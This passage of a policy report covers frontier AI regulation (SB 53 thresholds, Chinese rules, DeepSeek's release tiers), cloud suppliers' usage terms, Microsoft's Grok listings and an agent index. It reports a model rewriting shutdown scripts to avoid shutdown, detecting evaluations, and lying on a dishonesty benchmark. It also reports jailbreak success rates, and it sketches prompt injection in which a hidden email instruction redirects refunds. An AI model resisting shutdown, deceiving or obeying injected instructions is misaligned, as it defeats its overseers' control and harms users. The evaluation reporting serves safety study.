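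The consequences are greater for an efficient follower. If Anthropic could advance the frontier with less than 10²⁶ operations, a company that reaches the same capabilities some months later may well need no more than that. A follower that never trains a model above the threshold has no duties under any of the three laws, whatever its revenue. Mistral is probably an example, since its Large 4 model likely falls below the threshold. Mistral's 3,800 chips would have passed the EU's threshold in about a month, and at that rate they would have needed about ten months to reach California's.

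The threshold is also difficult to verify. If informed outsiders overestimated the computation behind Claude, a state official would struggle to show that a company with a borderline model had passed 10²⁶ operations. SB 53 partly addresses this. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definitions and consider whether outsiders could check them. The legislature would have to enact any change, whereas an earlier draft would have let the Attorney General adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report on implementing the law, still lists the choice of companies among the decisions that California faces.

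Regulators could measure the model instead of its training. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that laboratories voluntarily adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model has learned to compress text. A legal threshold of the same kind could cover an efficient model that a computing threshold misses. But Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss does not reflect the later stage of reinforcement learning, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. SB 53 does count the computation for that stage.

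The EU's threshold is lower than those of the three states, and the Commission can designate a smaller model that it considers a systemic risk. None of the states gave its regulator that power.

### What companies published in response

SB 53 prompted the leaders to publish new documents. Anthropic released its Frontier Compliance Framework on 19 December 2025, thirteen days before the law took effect (*Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, 2025). OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May, almost five months after the law took effect. The delay was not necessarily a breach, because SB 53 does not require a separate document and OpenAI's voluntary Preparedness Framework was already public.

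There is much less sign that the law led companies to publish frameworks for the first time. The number of companies with frameworks stayed at twelve over the winter in which SB 53 took effect. The Future of Life Institute credited five companies with new or fuller frameworks as the deadlines approached, but *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* had already listed all five among the twelve in December 2025. Transparency reports are even harder to attribute to the law, because a developer can satisfy it with a system card like those the leaders already published.

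Better evidence should arrive in 2027, when outsiders will be able to see for the first time which companies consider themselves covered. New York will publish a list of large frontier developers that have filed ownership statements, and a company that fails to file can face a penalty of $1,000 a day, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*. Illinois plans a similar list.

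### Compliance frameworks beside voluntary ones

The leaders' new documents largely restate the companies' earlier practices. Anthropic says much of its compliance framework evolved from practices it has followed for years. The framework covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, sabotage by AI systems and loss of control, and explains how the company tests for these risks, protects its model weights and responds to incidents. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sorts most risks into three tiers. The second tier for biological and chemical weapons matches the "High" threshold in the company's Preparedness Framework.

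OpenAI's document also serves as the public summary that the EU's Code of Practice requires. That probably explains why it covers harmful manipulation, which California's definition of catastrophic risk omits. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation and most of its tiers for loss of control exploratory. A follower that copied this document would get fairly precise thresholds for weapons and cyberattacks but only provisional ones for loss of control.

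The two kinds of document differ most in scope and legal force. OpenAI's governance framework covers only models that meet the legal definitions, while its Preparedness Framework does not depend on legal compute thresholds. A dangerous model trained with too little compute to meet those thresholds might therefore fall only under the voluntary policy. A large developer can be liable for breaking the framework it adopts under SB 53, but breaking a voluntary promise carries no penalty unless the company has misled the public about its risks.

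In December 2025 Anthropic argued that SB 53 would prevent companies from quietly abandoning their commitments as competition intensified. Two months later it openly dropped the central promise of its Responsible Scaling Policy. SB 53 did not require Anthropic to justify the change, because that duty covers only the compliance framework. A company that keeps its more ambitious promises in a separate voluntary policy can therefore drop them without having to justify the change under SB 53.

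### How much of enforcement the public can see

Only the Attorney General can sue for penalties under SB 53. Incident reports and summaries of internal risks are exempt from California's public records law, so outsiders cannot look up whether a particular company has reported anything. The state's first summary of incidents, due in January 2027, will not name companies, so it may not reveal whether any follower sent a report.

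The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow and excludes many serious events. For example, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's servers in July 2026. That would count only if it caused death, injury or a billion dollars of damage, or if the models deceived OpenAI to get around its controls in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk. The Assembly committee records that late amendments limited some categories to incidents that cause actual harm.

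Federal policy makes the future of these laws uncertain. CSIS describes a December 2025 executive order that created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the administration wants Congress to override them. SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it.

### Should small developers be exempt?

California's legislature said in its findings that it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. It also accepted that their models might pose significant catastrophic risks in future and that this could require more legislation.

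The main argument for an exemption is that the fixed costs of a framework, legal advice and an annual audit take up a larger share of a small company's money and time, with little benefit if its models can do little harm. For this reason, Anthropic recommends limiting transparency rules to established developers of the most capable models. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, goes further and includes New York's law in its "AI Terrible Ten", a list of state measures it associates with "mountains of paperwork".

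The laws may also create some work for companies outside the thresholds. National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026) advises firms that develop or deploy frontier models to check whether they are covered, and to keep checking because the definitions are likely to expand. It also suggests that businesses working with such models update their whistleblower policies. Lawyers who give this kind of advice could spread the leaders' practices to firms with no legal duty to adopt them, though the advice is not evidence that any firm has followed it.

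The argument from cost is weak for the start-ups that the revenue threshold exempts. At 10¹⁵ operations a second per chip, 10²⁶ operations take almost 28 million chip-hours, which would cost about $55 million even at $2 an hour. A company with that much to spend on computing can afford to write down which dangers it will test for. The computing threshold already excludes developers with modest budgets, so the revenue threshold mainly helps well-funded companies that have yet to sell much.

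The harm a model can do also doesn't depend directly on its developer's sales. Someone may misuse a powerful model before it has earned much, and a developer that gives away its weights may never earn much from it. A fairer exemption would depend on what a model can do. A state could require any company that trains a large general-purpose model to follow METR's two-stage template, running inexpensive benchmarks first and testing thoroughly only if the results are worrying. A small developer with a weak model would then have little to do, and an efficient follower could not avoid testing just because it had used less computation or earned less money.

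## Chinese developers: domestic rules, a national pledge and open-weight releases

DeepSeek, Alibaba, Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), Moonshot and MiniMax make many of the most capable open-weight models. They have users worldwide but answer first to the Chinese state. China regulates far more AI companies than California does, and with different aims. Of the five developers, only Z.ai and MiniMax signed the Seoul commitments, and neither is known to have published the safety framework it promised. DeepSeek did not sign, but it published a policy on severe risks on 3 December 2026.

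### Registration, content rules and national standards

China has regulated public generative AI services since August 2023. Providers must keep their output in line with "core socialist values". If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, its provider must also carry out a security assessment and register. The cryptocurrency exchange MEXC, which carried a summary of a paper on these rules, put the registry at 3,739 tools from about 2,353 firms in April 2025, with 250 to 300 tools added each month. Regulators often give little explanation for rejections and announce approvals mainly in periodic lists, so a company can learn little from its rivals' filings.

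These rules coerce developers on a scale that no American or European AI law approaches, but they require different work than the leaders' frameworks do. The China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) argues that the Communist Party's political goals remain central to its plans for AI, and that parts of the official idea of safety are "fundamentally unsafe by the standards of freer societies". A company could filter political speech very well without ever having tested whether its model helps people make a pathogen. The rules apply only to services offered to the public in China, so they do not cover a foreign company that downloads a Chinese model and runs it abroad.

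Official guidance has recently moved closer to the leaders' concerns. In September 2026, TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, issued *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0*, which includes preventing loss of control in one of its five principles and has an appendix on managing the risks of agents. The framework warns in its preface that AI already shows signs of improving itself, and raises the question of whether the technology could develop beyond human control. However, it is guidance rather than law, and it makes promoting innovation the first priority.

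State bodies have also begun testing models. In July, Chen (2026) reported on a state-led benchmark that covers problems such as data leaks and hallucinations, in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*. According to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, companies can register for assessments run by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state research institute. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that a major state-affiliated think tank found that most of the coding models it tested lacked sufficient safeguards against use in cyberattacks. The think tank gave loss of control a medium-to-low priority because it considered the danger unlikely in the near term.

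### The Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments

In December 2024 seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments, which China's AI industry alliance had organised. AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* also lists Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent as signers. The signers promised to set up teams for safety and risk management, test models rigorously, protect data and infrastructure, be more transparent and support safety research.

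The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found strong similarities between the Chinese pledge and the Seoul text, including promises to red-team for severe threats and to be open about what frontier models can and cannot do. Imitation is a likely explanation, since three Chinese developers had already signed the Seoul commitments. But the Chinese pledge is not known to include anything like Seoul's most checkable promise, which was to publish a framework with risk thresholds by a set date.

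Accounts differ on what the signers did next. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reported that the alliance's commitments reappeared in slightly expanded form at the 2025 World AI Conference in Shanghai, this time without DeepSeek. A critic of the article replied that the second document was only a work plan, which companies had no reason to sign yet. The critic added that in July 2025 DeepSeek and other large companies had disclosed on a CAICT website how they were carrying out the original commitments. If the critic is right, DeepSeek's absence means little, though the disclosures would still be the companies' own accounts of whether they had kept their promises.

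### What the five companies had published by late 2026

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute found that Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek had not published safety frameworks. It wrote that their ratings largely reflected Chinese regulation rather than "independent safety leadership", and that leaving the most extreme risks entirely to government guidance amounted to "complete passivity". Even so, Z.ai (0.88 out of 4.3) and Alibaba (0.87) scored higher than xAI and Mistral. DeepSeek scored 0.47, an F.

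The 2025 AI Agent Index, a survey of thirty agent products, nevertheless lists Z.ai as having a safety or trust framework. That category appears broader, since a general trust policy need not identify any dangerous ability or include a plan for handling it. With its July finding, the Future of Life Institute dropped its 2025 view that Z.ai had published a framework and came to agree with METR. Z.ai probably has some safety policies, but it is not known to have published the document it promised in Seoul.

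Test results are almost as scarce. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine Chinese companies, including all five discussed here, released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports that only 31 of them had a published safety result for that specific model, and only nine had one by the day of launch. The researchers found no safety disclosure for 813 of the models. The count gives a minor release from 2021 the same weight as a flagship model from 2026, so it probably makes recent practice look worse than it is. The companies may also have run tests privately.

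| Company | Pledges it is known to have signed | Framework for severe risks | Tests of a recent model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Chinese commitments | Policy summary, December 2026 | V4 Pro: outside test, published three months after the version it covers |
| Alibaba | Chinese commitments | None by July 2026 | Some results on models' tendency to misbehave |
| Z.ai | Seoul | None by July 2026 | GLM-5.3: cyber benchmarks and searches for software flaws with outside partners |
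| Moonshot | None confirmed | None known | None known for Kimi K3.1 Pro; outsiders tested Kimi K3 for comparison |
| MiniMax | Seoul | None by December 2025 | None known |

The test results that Z.ai published with GLM-5.3 in August 2026 mainly advertise what the model can do. *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) reports a score of 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of reasoning about software vulnerabilities, slightly above the 83.8% Anthropic's Mythos 5 scored at its debut. Z.ai also worked with two universities and several security companies, using the model to find 2,436 verified flaws in 269 software projects. These results are useful to defenders, but they also show that the model could be dangerous, and they do not measure how well it refuses to help attackers.

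Z.ai responded to that danger by delaying the release of the weights. A researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing safety consultancy, said in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) that they knew of no Chinese laboratory that had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before. No known Chinese rule required the delay. The weights were public by October, when the report on the model's Firefox attacks appeared.

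### Concordia AI's test of DeepSeek V4 Pro

The most detailed outside test of a Chinese model is Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), published in late November. DeepSeek commissioned the assessment and paid a fee that the two companies agreed in advance, regardless of the results. Concordia AI designed and ran the tests, and DeepSeek could not review or block the findings.

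The testers compared the August version of V4 Pro with the April version and with GLM 5.3, Kimi K3 and OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol. They covered cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control, and ran tests with and without guardrails, meaning filters outside the model. In all five areas, V4 Pro's dangerous abilities were below those of the best open-weight and proprietary models. It could help a user find and exploit software flaws but could not carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. It did better than the human baseline on some biology tests.

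Its safeguards were weaker. Its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100 when testers used jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals) and adapted them to its responses. Guardrails improved its resistance by 18 to 47 points, with the largest gain in biology. The model rewrote shutdown scripts to avoid being switched off in 40% of relevant cases without guardrails and in 12% with them.

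The model might behave better or worse in real use than the shutdown figures suggest, because it often detected that it was being tested on well-known benchmarks of this kind. Concordia AI also tested the model only through its inputs and outputs, so the results provide little evidence about what someone could do by retraining the weights.

Other testers found similar weaknesses. Stan (2026), in *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control*, cites an earlier stress test by the American research group FAR.AI, which called V4 Pro's built-in safeguards brittle in high-risk areas. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reported in October that a Chinese safety group had found stronger controls than in earlier DeepSeek models, but that the model could still disable software meant to shut it down and follow deceptive instructions during long tasks.

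A year earlier, in September 2025, the American government compared three older DeepSeek models with four American reference models, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation issued interim findings from technical evaluation*. With a common jailbreak, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

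### Why open weights weaken a developer's safeguards

Like Mistral with Large 4, the Chinese developers cannot recall a model once its weights are public. They can still add a filter, close an abusive account or withdraw the model, but only on their own services.

Downloaded weights also do not include the safeguards that run on a developer's servers. Z.ai announced three kinds of protection for GLM-5.3: screening risky requests, monitoring the model's work and training it to refuse malicious tasks. A company that hosts its own copy receives only the refusal training, which it can remove with further training. Concordia AI's figures of 12% and 40% roughly indicate how much can depend on whether the host adds its own guardrails.

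These limits weaken two of the ways safety practices spread. A regulator can order a developer to fix or withdraw a model, but the order will not affect copies that people have already downloaded. A supplier that makes safety a condition of access has little leverage if its customer can download a similar model for free.

Open weights help with outside verification because researchers can examine a model without asking its developer for access. Z.ai's founder, Tang Jie, argues that security comes from openness, not barriers (Popa, 2026, *Zhipu's founder makes the case for open frontier AI*). But outsiders can examine a model this way only after its release, when the developer can no longer take it back.

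### DeepSeek's rules for releasing weights

DeepSeek's new policy addresses this problem by requiring separate approvals for offering a model through its hosted service and for releasing the model's weights. 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, reports that every model intended for open release must be tested without the service's guardrails for risks involving cyberattacks, chemical and biological threats, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

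DeepSeek then places the model in one of three tiers for each risk, as 程 (2026), in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*, explains:

| Tier | Compared with other models | Conditions for releasing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Ordinary safety assessment |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the frontier | Analysis of "red lines", strict safeguards, consideration of a phased release, and approval by an ethics committee |
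| L3 | At or above the frontier | Committee approval, and an internal record showing a safety margin between the remaining risk and the red lines |

Grading each risk separately avoids a gap in G42's framework, which could let a generally weak model escape scrutiny even if it is dangerous in one field. But because the grades depend on comparison with other open models, DeepSeek's next model may drop from L2 to L1 without being any safer if a rival releases a more dangerous one. This is partly reasonable, because a weaker model adds little for an attacker who can already download a stronger one. However, it also lets the least cautious developer set the level at which everyone else's extra checks begin. The version of V4 Pro that Concordia AI tested would probably count as L1 for every risk, despite its behaviour in the shutdown tests.

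The committee has at least seven members from DeepSeek's management and teams, and may invite outside experts when necessary, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026). *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) adds that the teams evaluating safety must be independent of those managing releases. It also notes that the policy relies on expert judgement instead of numerical limits, and that DeepSeek does not promise to publish its full analysis of safety margins for the most capable models.

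The origins of DeepSeek's policy are easier to trace than its effects. The policy refers to red lines from a framework that Concordia AI wrote with the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute that published the framework's first version in 2025 along with test results. This is good evidence that the practice spread through Chinese professionals. European law may also have contributed, since the policy uses the EU's term "systemic risk" and covers nearly the same four dangers as the Code of Practice. But DeepSeek has not signed the Code, and no known law required it to publish the policy.

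### Deference to the state, or work that outsiders cannot see?

One interpretation of this record is that Chinese developers do what the state requires and little more. The missing frameworks, the scarce test results, and the contrast between thousands of registrations and nine sets of safety results published by launch all support this interpretation.

The other is that English-language trackers overlook work that companies do not publish or describe only in Chinese. DIGITIMES relayed a *South China Morning Post* report that DeepSeek had quietly completed an evaluation of frontier risks without revealing its scope or timing. Experts said the authorities' wariness about AI threats makes companies reluctant to publish findings that could damage market confidence. Sarah Sun of the AI Governance Exchange, a non-profit in Singapore, said American laboratories have the opposite incentive because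 publishing risk reports helps them raise money.

Undisclosed work could explain many low conduct scores, but it does not excuse Z.ai and MiniMax for failing to publish what they promised in Seoul. The argument that companies wait for orders has also become weaker for some of them. Z.ai delayed a release and DeepSeek paid for a test it could not control, apparently without being ordered to do either. Tencent had two safety firms test its Hy4 model before releasing it in November 2026. There is still no comparable evidence for Moonshot or MiniMax.

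DeepSeek's next release will show whether the company follows its policy. It has promised that each new model card will list the risks it assessed, summarize the results and explain why it released the model.

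## Cloud providers and model suppliers: what their terms require of dependent companies

Companies that supply followers with computing power, customers or models can impose safety duties by contract, without new legislation. Microsoft Azure, Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Google Cloud are the largest cloud providers, and most agent products run on models from Anthropic, Google or OpenAI. All of these companies publish rules for their customers, but these mostly cover how customers use AI and seldom how they develop it. None requires customers to have a safety framework or publish a system card.

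### Renting computers to train a model

A start-up that rents computers to train its own model accepts the provider's general acceptable-use policy. Google Cloud's policy forbids customers to break the law, spread malware, commit fraud or send spam, and the company can suspend those who do. The policy does not require customers to test newly trained models for dangerous abilities. Magic, a Google Cloud customer, therefore did not need a safety policy to satisfy these terms, although a private contract could have required one.

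AWS has similar bans, and it may investigate suspected violations and cut off access. When judging a customer, it may consider the customer's processes for preventing or removing prohibited content. This gives customers some reason to build internal controls, but those controls concern illegal or abusive material, not the abilities of a model in training.

### Selling a model through a cloud catalogue

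A developer can also offer its model in a cloud provider's catalogue, such as Microsoft Foundry (formerly Azure AI Foundry) or Amazon Bedrock. The provider has more reason to check a model it sells to its own customers. According to Microsoft's *Safety evaluations transparency note*, the company evaluates the models it sells directly against its own responsible AI standards and treats the rest of its catalogue separately. The use policies of AWS and Google Cloud do not require outside models to pass a safety test before listing, though either company may agree conditions privately.

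Customers who use a model through a cloud provider's catalogue often have to follow both the provider's rules and the model maker's. In guidance for public bodies, AWS tells Bedrock customers to check whether the model's maker allows their intended use before they spend money on engineering. Only some makers will consider exceptions to their restrictions.

### Building a product on a supplier's model

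Microsoft has a single code of conduct for all customers of its AI services. AWS (2025) has a shorter policy that also covers other companies' models on its platform. Google adds its *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) to its general cloud terms. The two model suppliers revised their rules in November 2026. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) took effect on 20 November, and ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy* dates the current version of Anthropic's *Usage Policy* to 12 November.

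| Duty | Microsoft | AWS | Google Cloud | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banned uses (examples) | Malware, deception, social scoring, sexual content | Disinformation, impersonation, weapons that kill without human control | Illegal activity, malware, fraud | Weapons, cyberattacks, gambling, political campaigning | Weapons, cyberattacks, surveillance, election deception |
| Disclosure to users | Required for AI output, decisions and actions | None | No general duty, but a ban on deceptively presenting AI work as human | No general duty, but a ban on impersonation and false professional credentials | Required for public chatbots and agents, and for high-risk advice and decisions |
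| Human review | Required for consequential decisions | Required for consequential decisions | Required for harmful automated decisions in high-risk fields | Required for high-stakes actions, for example in credit or medicine | Required from a qualified person for high-risk advice and decisions |
| Testing | Thorough and continuous, for every application | Required for consequential decisions | None | None | No general duty |
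| Incident reports | Requests reports of suspected abuse | None | None | Offers a way to report misuse | Requests reports of harmful output |
| Audit rights | None, but can end access at its sole discretion | Customers must supply information on request | None, but can suspend service | None, but monitors use and can withdraw access | None, but monitors use and can suspend access |

A start-up that uses Claude on Bedrock to rank job applicants for employers would have to satisfy both AWS and Anthropic. AWS requires it to assess the risks, test the product and arrange human oversight. Anthropic requires that a qualified person with the authority to change the ranking review it before the employer acts on it, and that applicants be told AI was involved. Anthropic's *Usage policy update* of August 2025 had limited such duties to consumer-facing uses, which would probably have exempted this start-up.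 With an OpenAI model, the start-up would still need human review but would have no general duty to tell applicants.

Microsoft added requirements for autonomous systems in April 2025. Customers must let people monitor an agent's actions and intervene, set up warnings of failures, and clearly document what the system can do, its limits and how it makes decisions. The documentation requirement is the closest any term in these policies comes to requiring a system card, but customers do not have to publish the documentation.

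Suppliers also restrict the kind of adversarial testing that leaders carry out on their own models. OpenAI bans "unsolicited safety testing" and attempts to get around its safeguards, though it allows evaluation and benchmarking. Anthropic requires permission for jailbreaking, and Google Cloud lets customers probe its services for weaknesses only if their contract allows it. Microsoft permits testing under its own penetration-testing rules. These limits are understandable because a supplier cannot easily distinguish a tester from an attacker, but they mean an agent company may need permission to test its product properly.

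One rule concerns how followers develop models. OpenAI forbids customers from using its models or their outputs to train substitutes for them, arguing that this can transfer the models' abilities without their safeguards. Anthropic also bans training on its models' outputs without permission. The safety argument is reasonable, but the rule also protects the suppliers from competition, and a follower could obey it while training an equally dangerous model on other data.

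### Microsoft's listing of Grok

Microsoft's dealings with xAI are the best-documented case of a cloud provider delaying a follower's model over safety. GeekWire's *Elon and Satya together again* reported that Microsoft began hosting and billing for Grok 3 in May 2025. xAI did not publish its first model card until that August, so Microsoft evidently did not require one to list the model.

On 9 July 2025 xAI released Grok 4, again without a system card (Nolan 2025, *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*). Grok's recent expressions of sympathy for Nazism had already alarmed people inside Microsoft, according to *Microsoft is cautiously onboarding Grok 4 following Hitler concerns* (The Verge, August 2025). Microsoft red-teamed the model throughout July, and one source called some of the early results "very ugly". Microsoft puts most of OpenAI's new models on Azure on the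 day of release, but it planned to offer Grok 4 only to a handful of customers in a private preview.

The full listing followed in September. Microsoft's *Grok 4 is now available in Azure AI Foundry* described a month of work with xAI on responsible design and said that Azure's content filter would be on by default. Microsoft's *Grok 4* (2025) reported that the company's tests still found the model "less aligned than other models" that it sold directly, with a higher risk of harmful content and lower scores on safety and jailbreak tests. Microsoft delayed the model and then sold it with a warning, without requiring it to match those other models.

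| Model on Azure | Microsoft's published finding | Safeguards for customers |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, January 2025 | Less aligned than other models | Filter on by default; customers' own tests recommended |
| Grok 4, September 2025 | Less aligned than other models sold directly | Filter on by default; safety instructions and customers' own tests advised |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, February 2026 | Less safe than other models sold directly | Built-in safety prompt that customers cannot disable; filter and safety instructions required |
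| Grok 4.3, 2026 | Less safe, with significantly more successful jailbreaks | Filter and safety instructions required |
| Grok 4.6, August 2026 | None in the listing | No specific filter or test in the listing |

Microsoft made its conditions stricter as it added models. Moneypenny (2026) announced the permanent safety prompt on 27 February in *Grok 4.0 Goes GA in Microsoft Foundry and Grok 4.1 Fast Arrives*. Six weeks earlier, X had stopped Grok from undressing people in photographs after a worldwide backlash (Channels TV, *Musk’s Grok Barred From Undressing Images After Global Backlash*, 2026). Microsoft is not known to have suspended any Grok model over the images. Microsoft's *grok-4-1-fast-non-reasoning* and *grok-4.3* both make the filter compulsory but warn that the required safeguards "will probably not mitigate all the risks". These measures protect Azure's customers but not people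 who use Grok on X.

Microsoft has been less strict about disclosure. Microsoft's *Grok 4.2 Reasoning* (2026) repeats a warning about Grok 4.1 instead of reporting a finding about Grok 4.2, and notes that xAI gave no information on several points, including the model's architecture. Microsoft's *grok-4.6* has no section on safety evaluations, and the launch announcement, reposted as Argonsys' *Grok 4.6 comes to Microsoft Foundry Models*, has no warning. Grok 4.6 may have done better in Microsoft's tests, or Microsoft may have stopped publishing the comparison.

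### Whether xAI changed its own practice

xAI's documentation improved during this period. It finished its safety framework and published its first model card in August 2025, between the reports of a private preview and the full Azure launch. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reports tests under that framework for weapons of mass destruction, cybersecurity and harmful manipulation. xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) covers cyberattacks, biology, jailbreaks and honesty, although xAI describes its primary purpose as detailing the model's capabilities. Progress was uneven: Forkast's *SpaceXAI ships Grok 4.5* reported that Grok 4.5 came out in July 2026 without a model card, though xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* now exists.

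The dates are consistent with pressure from Microsoft, but xAI also had its Seoul promise to keep, press criticism over Grok 4 to answer and new EU duties to meet. Microsoft is not known to have asked for either document.

The framework also did little to restrain xAI's next release. AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* criticised the framework's main test for misalignment, which allowed xAI to deploy a model if it was dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a benchmark that measures whether models lie under pressure. A week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which was dishonest 71.9% of the time, according to a postscript to the article. xAI argued that the risk was low because few people would use a coding model as a general assistant. Microsoft already had Grok Code Fast 1 in its catalogue when it launched Grok 4, so it was not holding xAI to xAI's own threshold.

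### DeepSeek on the same platform

DeepSeek's R1 reached Azure much faster. Microsoft listed it on 29 January 2025, nine days after its release, while reportedly investigating whether DeepSeek had abused Microsoft's and OpenAI's services (Kowatek's *Microsoft brings a DeepSeek model to its cloud* (2025)). Microsoft said it had tested the model rigorously. *Microsoft tests Grok 4 in restricted Azure preview* (Çıtak, 2025) contrasts this speed, which Microsoft's chief executive had pushed for, with the caution over Grok.

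Yet Microsoft's assessments of the two models were almost the same. Microsoft's *DeepSeek-R1-0528* (2025), the listing for an updated R1, also describes the model as less aligned than others. It recommends the content filter, which Microsoft lets customers turn off, while the later Grok listings require it. Poor test results alone evidently do not determine how fast Microsoft lists a model or what conditions it sets. Publicity and commercial demand probably matter too.

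Microsoft also had less influence over DeepSeek than over xAI. R1's weights are public under a permissive licence, so Microsoft or any other host could run its own copy without DeepSeek's help. DeepSeek is not known to have changed its practices because of the listing.

### Which safeguards a dependent company inherits

A company that builds on a supplier's model gets some safeguards without any extra work. The model already refuses many harmful requests. Azure applies a content filter to R1's inputs and outputs by default, according to Microsoft's *DeepSeek R1*. AWS may scan Bedrock for violations of its own policies or the model maker's, and Google Cloud's *Abuse monitoring* describes a similar process. Anthropic monitors for misuse and can block some outputs as the model produces them.

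These safeguards work best on requests that are obviously harmful. If a retailer's agent can issue refunds, a customer's email could contain a hidden instruction to send money to a stranger. The model may not recognise the trick, and the supplier's monitoring may not flag the refund as unusual. The company that built the agent has to limit refunds, restrict which accounts the agent can reach, require approval for unusual payments and test the whole product with hostile emails. It must also decide what users see. Microsoft warns that R1's written reasoning may contain more harmful material than its final answer, and suggests that customers consider hiding it.

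AWS's *Responsible use* describes safety as a responsibility that AWS shares with its customers. Anthropic makes customers responsible for whatever their agents do through tools, browsers and connected systems. For machines that could injure someone, it requires that a qualified person be able to stop the equipment at any time and that limits on speed or force not depend on the model's output.

Dependent companies can pass suppliers' rules on to their own customers with almost no effort. Optro's *AI Acceptable Use Policies* (2026) is a one-page list of links to the policies of Microsoft, Anthropic, OpenAI and AWS. Customers can use such a list to find out which rules apply, but it is not evidence that anyone has tested the product.

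### Suspensions and the limits of leverage

OpenAI used to review developers' applications before they launched. In October 2022 it stopped making developers wait for approval, and two weeks later it stopped requiring them to register their applications. It now relies mainly on monitoring and requires prior approval only in special cases, such as national security work and services that give third parties direct access to its models.

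Suppliers sometimes cut customers off. In November 2025 OpenAI suspended the toy maker FoloToy, but only after the American consumer group PIRG found that the company's AI teddy bear discussed sexual fetishes and told testers where to find knives. FoloToy withdrew the bear, carried out a safety review and resumed sales within weeks. Bad publicity may have mattered as much as the suspension. Cloud providers can have even more power. When AWS stopped hosting the social network Parler in January 2021 because of violent posts, Parler was offline for about a month.

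Few AI developers are as exposed as Parler was. xAI trained Grok 4 on its own supercomputer, and it sells Grok 4.6 directly and through OpenRouter, Vercel, Cloudflare, Snowflake and Databricks. If Microsoft stopped offering Grok, xAI could lose some business customers, but it could still sell the model elsewhere. Agent companies can often change models without changing clouds, and Microsoft advertises how easily customers can switch between the models in its catalogue. A supplier that enforces strict rules loses revenue, and the customer may move to a more permissive rival or an open-weight model.

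Suppliers can also reward precautions. Microsoft offers customers protection against some copyright claims over AI output, but only if they have put in place the safeguards listed in its *Customer Copyright Commitment Required Mitigations*. A customer that removes the safeguards risks losing that protection when someone sues, so customers have a reason to comply even if Microsoft does not inspect every product.

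### Should suppliers regulate their customers?

Some people object to any supplier acting as a regulator. A few companies, some of which compete with their customers, can decide which lawful businesses may use a general-purpose technology. They can also make exceptions for favoured customers. OpenAI grants them to selected partners, and Anthropic may adjust its restrictions for governments. OpenAI allows appeals against its decisions, while under Microsoft's code, Microsoft alone decides.

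The objection is strongest against bans on lawful activities, such as OpenAI's on political campaigning or Microsoft's on erotic chatbots, but free speech is not decisive even there. *Grok, ‘Censorship,’ & the Collapse of Accountability* (DiResta and Szóka, 2026) argues that free-speech rhetoric obscured responsibility for the real harm that Grok's sexualised images caused. The objection is much weaker against a duty to test a product before selling it, because the customer remains free to choose its business. Of the five companies in the table, only Microsoft requires testing for every application.

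## Agent companies: what thirty products disclose about safety

Most suppliers do not require customers to test a finished product, so an agent company largely decides what to test and publish. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) examined thirty prominent agents and found that most developers disclosed little about safety, although ordinary security certificates were common. Only four of the agents had their own system cards, and all four came from Anthropic, Google or OpenAI.

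### How the researchers chose and described the products

The researchers used chatbots with web search to find 95 candidates, then made the final selection themselves. A product had to pursue broad goals with little supervision, choose its own tools, change things outside the conversation and handle varied tasks. It also had to be publicly available and usable without programming skills. Finally, it had to be important by some measure, such as having at least 10,000 searches, a developer worth at least $1 billion, or a developer that had signed the Seoul commitments. The thirty that qualified were twelve chat applications, five browser agents and thirteen enterprise platforms, which businesses use to automate their work.

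The researchers filled in 45 fields for each product, from price to outside testing. They used public information available by 31 December 2025 and comments from developers, and ran no tests of their own. Seven researchers divided the fields among themselves, so the same person usually judged a given field for every product. At least one colleague reviewed each entry, and the team settled discrepancies in 37 of the 1,350 fields.

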